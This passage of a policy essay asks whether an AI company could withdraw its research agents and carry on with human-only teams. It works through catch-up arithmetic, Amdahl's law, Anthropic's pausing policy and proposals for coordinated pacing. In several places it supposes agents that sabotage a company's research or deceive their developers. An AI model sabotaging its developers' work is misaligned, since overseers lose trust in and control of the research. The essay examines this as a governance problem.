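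No frontier AI company appears to have published a test of its own researchers working without AI. Agents did some of the work during OpenAI's September pause, so it doesn't count as such a test. The companies that built their first models before 2023 did so with people who had never depended on agents, so their success can't show how well people would do after years of depending on agents.

A company that ran such a test would also have to make sure its staff stopped using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35 percent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the next, after stricter warnings, about 25 percent still did. The problem went away only when Shen and Tamkin recruited people through a different platform and recorded their screens.

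Researchers at a laboratory would have better reasons to comply with a ban on AI than those freelancers, who were paid a flat fee and told to work fast. But they would also be under more pressure when a training run broke, and they would have a chatbot on their phones. A few people cheating in a drill would make the results look too good. In a real withdrawal, ordered because the company no longer trusted its models, they could let one of those models back into the work.

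## Is a slower human programme worth having if rivals keep using AI?

A company whose staff can take over the agents' work and keep AI out of it still has to decide whether the slower research is worth funding. That depends partly on its rivals. A slow programme can still be at the frontier if they withdraw their AI too, but otherwise its value depends on how soon they pull ahead.

### How soon the others overtake

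The example below is arithmetic, not a forecast. It counts progress in months of work at the AI-run pace, so a company with agents advances one month every month. A company without them advances p months every month, where p is the share of the pace that it keeps. A follower that starts g months behind and moves at the full pace draws level when t − g = pt, which gives

t = g / (1 − p)

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. If they stay four months behind the frontier, they will take 8 months to overtake a company that drops to half pace, and about 5 months to overtake one that keeps only 18 percent of its pace, the lower figure from the model of labour and chips.

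According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table counts "a few months" as two months.

| Pace the company keeps | American rival, 2 months behind | Open models, 4 months behind | Chinese models, 6 to 12 months behind |
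|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months | 12 to 24 months |
| 18% | 2.4 months | 4.9 months | 7 to 15 months |
| None (research stops) | 2 months | 4 months | 6 to 12 months |

The formula assumes that the company starts level with the leader, slows down on the first day and learns nothing from its rivals. The company will fall behind later if it can learn from what rivals publish, and sooner if the AI-run frontier keeps accelerating.

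Followers may also slow down if they depend on the company that has slowed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI, argues that slowing the United States would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress (interview in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). His argument is weaker if only one American company slows down, since followers could copy another leader.

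Being overtaken by open models would matter most for revenue. Customers have little reason to pay for a model worse than one they can download, so a company might be able to fund the programme from model sales for about eight months at most.

Anthropic has given some indication of how much lost time it will accept. In November it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial". By the arithmetic above, a company working at half its normal pace would lose six weeks of progress in three months, and one working at 18 percent would lose that much in about seven weeks. Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of progress, because its other research could continue while the training run waited.

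### Why the last human steps get more expensive

Competition also makes it harder for a company to keep people in research while its agents are running. Under Amdahl's law, the steps that aren't sped up limit the overall pace, which is how staff can be twelve times as productive in a company that moves twice as fast. When agents speed up the rest of the research, the steps that still depend on people limit the pace, so a company competing with rivals has a reason to take people out of them.

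Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, and people spend 10 of them choosing experiments and approving results. If the company removed those 10 days, the cycle would be only 1.1 times as fast. Suppose AI then does the other 90 days of work in 9. The cycle takes 19 days, and removing the human steps would make it 2.1 times as fast. If AI did that work in a single day, removing them would make the cycle 11 times as fast. The human steps take 10 days in each case, but the company gives up more progress by keeping them as AI speeds up the rest of the work.

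Pistillo and colleagues add that the pressure is greatest when companies think an early lead could become permanent. They quote an industry expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this will think even a short withdrawal could put it behind permanently.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because Amdahl's law applies only to steps that hold up the rest. While a model trains for three months, people can study the previous one without delaying anything. If Claude sessions spend 80 percent of their time waiting for a person, each could in principle finish five times as fast without the wait, but a researcher who runs several sessions at once may lose little while one of them waits. The law shows how much a human step slows the work, and a company can decide that the step is worth the delay.

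Anthropic's policy on pausing development now depends partly on its rivals. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause, regardless of what rivals did, whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

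This worry is reasonable, but it weakens the promise most when the race is close. If American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant. The reasoning also depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies that would overtake it, a claim that would be hard to defend if it had just discovered that its own agents were sabotaging its research.

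Anthropic has since done more than the new policy seems to require, pausing some training in the summer and postponing its next model in the autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This condition is broader than inadequate safeguards on one model, and he does not explain how the company would know it had been met.

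### What people can do from behind

A slower human programme can be useful without leading the field if it has another purpose. A company may want to find out why its agents misbehaved, test the safety of models it already has, or keep enough people in practice to supervise agents later. A rival's better model does not make this work less useful. Rivals also can't investigate the company's agents for it, because they don't have the agents' weights and logs.

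Comparing the slow programme with the pace of AI-run research can also be misleading. A company that has withdrawn its agents because it no longer trusts them can't safely work at that pace, so its choice may be between slow research and none.

In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". A human-only team could therefore learn a lot from safety research on the models a company already has.

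But Amodei's comparison also suggests that the team's findings would become less useful as newer models behaved differently. Studying open models could partly solve this. After eight months at half pace, the team could download a model better than any it had built. The company would still have lost customers, but its safety researchers would have a more relevant model to study. They would need to keep it confined, and could not assume that it had the same faults as the company's own models.

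Kokotajlo raises a more serious objection to relying on people for safety research. He thinks even a decade of human-only research would probably not be enough to solve alignment. Some failures could stay hidden until it was too late to fix them, and developers might have to stop and retrain with different methods several times on the way to superintelligence. He is more hopeful if people can first develop trustworthy AI researchers at about human level. A billion of these, thinking 100 times as fast as people, might solve the problem in a few years.

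This is the judgement of one forecaster, Kokotajlo, who is not sure a decade would be enough even with AI's help. His estimate is also for making superintelligence safe, which is far harder than diagnosing a fault in one model. If he is right, a slow human programme could help a company recover from a failure but could not take it safely to superintelligence. People would still have to decide whether the first AI researchers were trustworthy, so human research could matter a great deal at that stage.

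A company that falls behind also loses some influence over its rivals. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic is a "race to the top", in which its safety practices attract recruits and other companies copy those practices to compete. He says this works better for a company in the lead, but concedes in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that Anthropic could therefore set an example from second place, and that racing for the lead also encourages others to race. Neither considers a company that has fallen eight months behind, which would probably find it harder to attract the best recruits.

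### Slowing down together

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a problem in game theory. All of them might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but each gains an advantage by continuing, whatever the others do. In the example above, a company that halves its pace loses a month of ground to its rivals every two months, unless they halve their pace too.

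More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies made a similar point in a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Clark reproduces in full in *Import AI 467*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warn that companies and countries face intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to coordinate a slowdown.

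The signatories are asking for the ability to slow down, without committing anyone to use it. They call for neither a stop nor a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. This probably made the statement easier to sign. The signatories include Amodei and chief scientists or co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

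In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind several American AI safety laws called on the companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development, and to work together until safety had overtaken the race for capability.

In his September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to begin setting standards voluntarily because legislation is slow. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

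The evaluators matter most to a company thinking of slowing down, because it needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down too. Altman said OpenAI would also adopt this step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the essay but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. If companies did only that, a slow programme would still fall behind, and outsiders could no longer use public models to judge how far.

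### Plan A

In July, the AI Futures Project published a much more ambitious proposal, *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. It describes a scenario that its writers recommend but do not predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the plan, explains how this would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The planners think about 98.5 percent of existing chips could be found. The chips would go to data centres that both sides could inspect. The governments would then raise a shared limit on AI capability, and pause in the mid-2030s when AI was about as capable as the best human experts.

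Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, so a human-only team could read about its rivals' discoveries instead of repeating them. The team would still need enough people and chips to use what it learned.

The plan addresses the chips that would accumulate during a slowdown. If the deal collapsed after several years, companies could resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, and progress would be faster than if they had never stopped. Kokotajlo therefore wants data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if it fails. The same danger would arise if companies across the industry stopped using AI in research but kept buying chips.

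The planners put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. A company can hardly base its fallback plan on these odds. Smaller agreements look more likely, and they would also reduce what a company loses by going slower.

### The speed limit proposed in November

On 30 November, Amodei proposed such an agreement in the form of a law that would limit how fast AI can improve AI. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because he wants its benefits, believes companies can build it safely and does not want authoritarian states to develop it first.

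Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for its own frontier models. Amodei describes the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

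In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of full recursive self-improvement and the capabilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

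Even these totals are too high, because the company can keep using its previous model while it waits. If a new model makes research r times as fast as the old one did, the company loses only W(1 − 1/r) days of progress by waiting W days. If each model makes research 20 percent faster, the company loses a little over two days in a 14-day wait and 15 days in a 90-day wait. If each model doubles the pace, it loses 7 and 45 days.

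The wait may still be worthwhile, because it gives people time to study a model before that model helps build its successor. But it looks like a weak way to slow the race unless each model is a very large improvement on the last.

Not all other companies have slowed down. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, most recently on 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after its announcement, so investors do not seem to have reacted badly. But one morning's trading in a newly listed company is little evidence of how they would react to a withdrawal lasting months.

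### Why none of the plans relies on people alone

None of these proposals would have people do AI research without AI. The employees want tools for pacing automated research, and Amodei's speed limit restricts only the newest models and exempts safety work. Plan A depends on enormous numbers of AIs working as researchers to solve alignment. Kokotajlo comes closest to valuing human-only research when he says AI companies should have automated other people's jobs first and their own last, but his plan starts from the fact that they did the opposite.

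A general return to human-only research would be difficult to police. Inspectors could detect a training run on 100,000 chips, but a coding assistant runs on very few. Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep a small group of freelancers from using AI in a task that took about half an hour. Governments would have to keep thousands of researchers from using it for years, while every company had a reason to cheat.

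Cheating would also bring a greater advantage than under Plan A. The planners estimate that a secret project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. It would also struggle to keep up with the permitted projects, which would have far more chips and could use AI. If the permitted projects relied on people alone, a secret project using AI agents would have a much better chance of overtaking them.

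A limit on research chips would be easier to check, because inspectors would not have to know whether a person or an agent had written the code. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use at least 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers, leaving at most 20 percent for research.

Such a limit would also reduce the advantage of using agents, because they would have fewer chips for their experiments. If a company now uses half its computing power for research, the limit would cut its research chips by 60 percent. In the earlier model with doubled chips and an elasticity of 0.5, a human-only team would keep 60 percent of the AI-run pace instead of 40 percent. On the same assumptions, open models would take 10 months to overtake the team instead of about 7.
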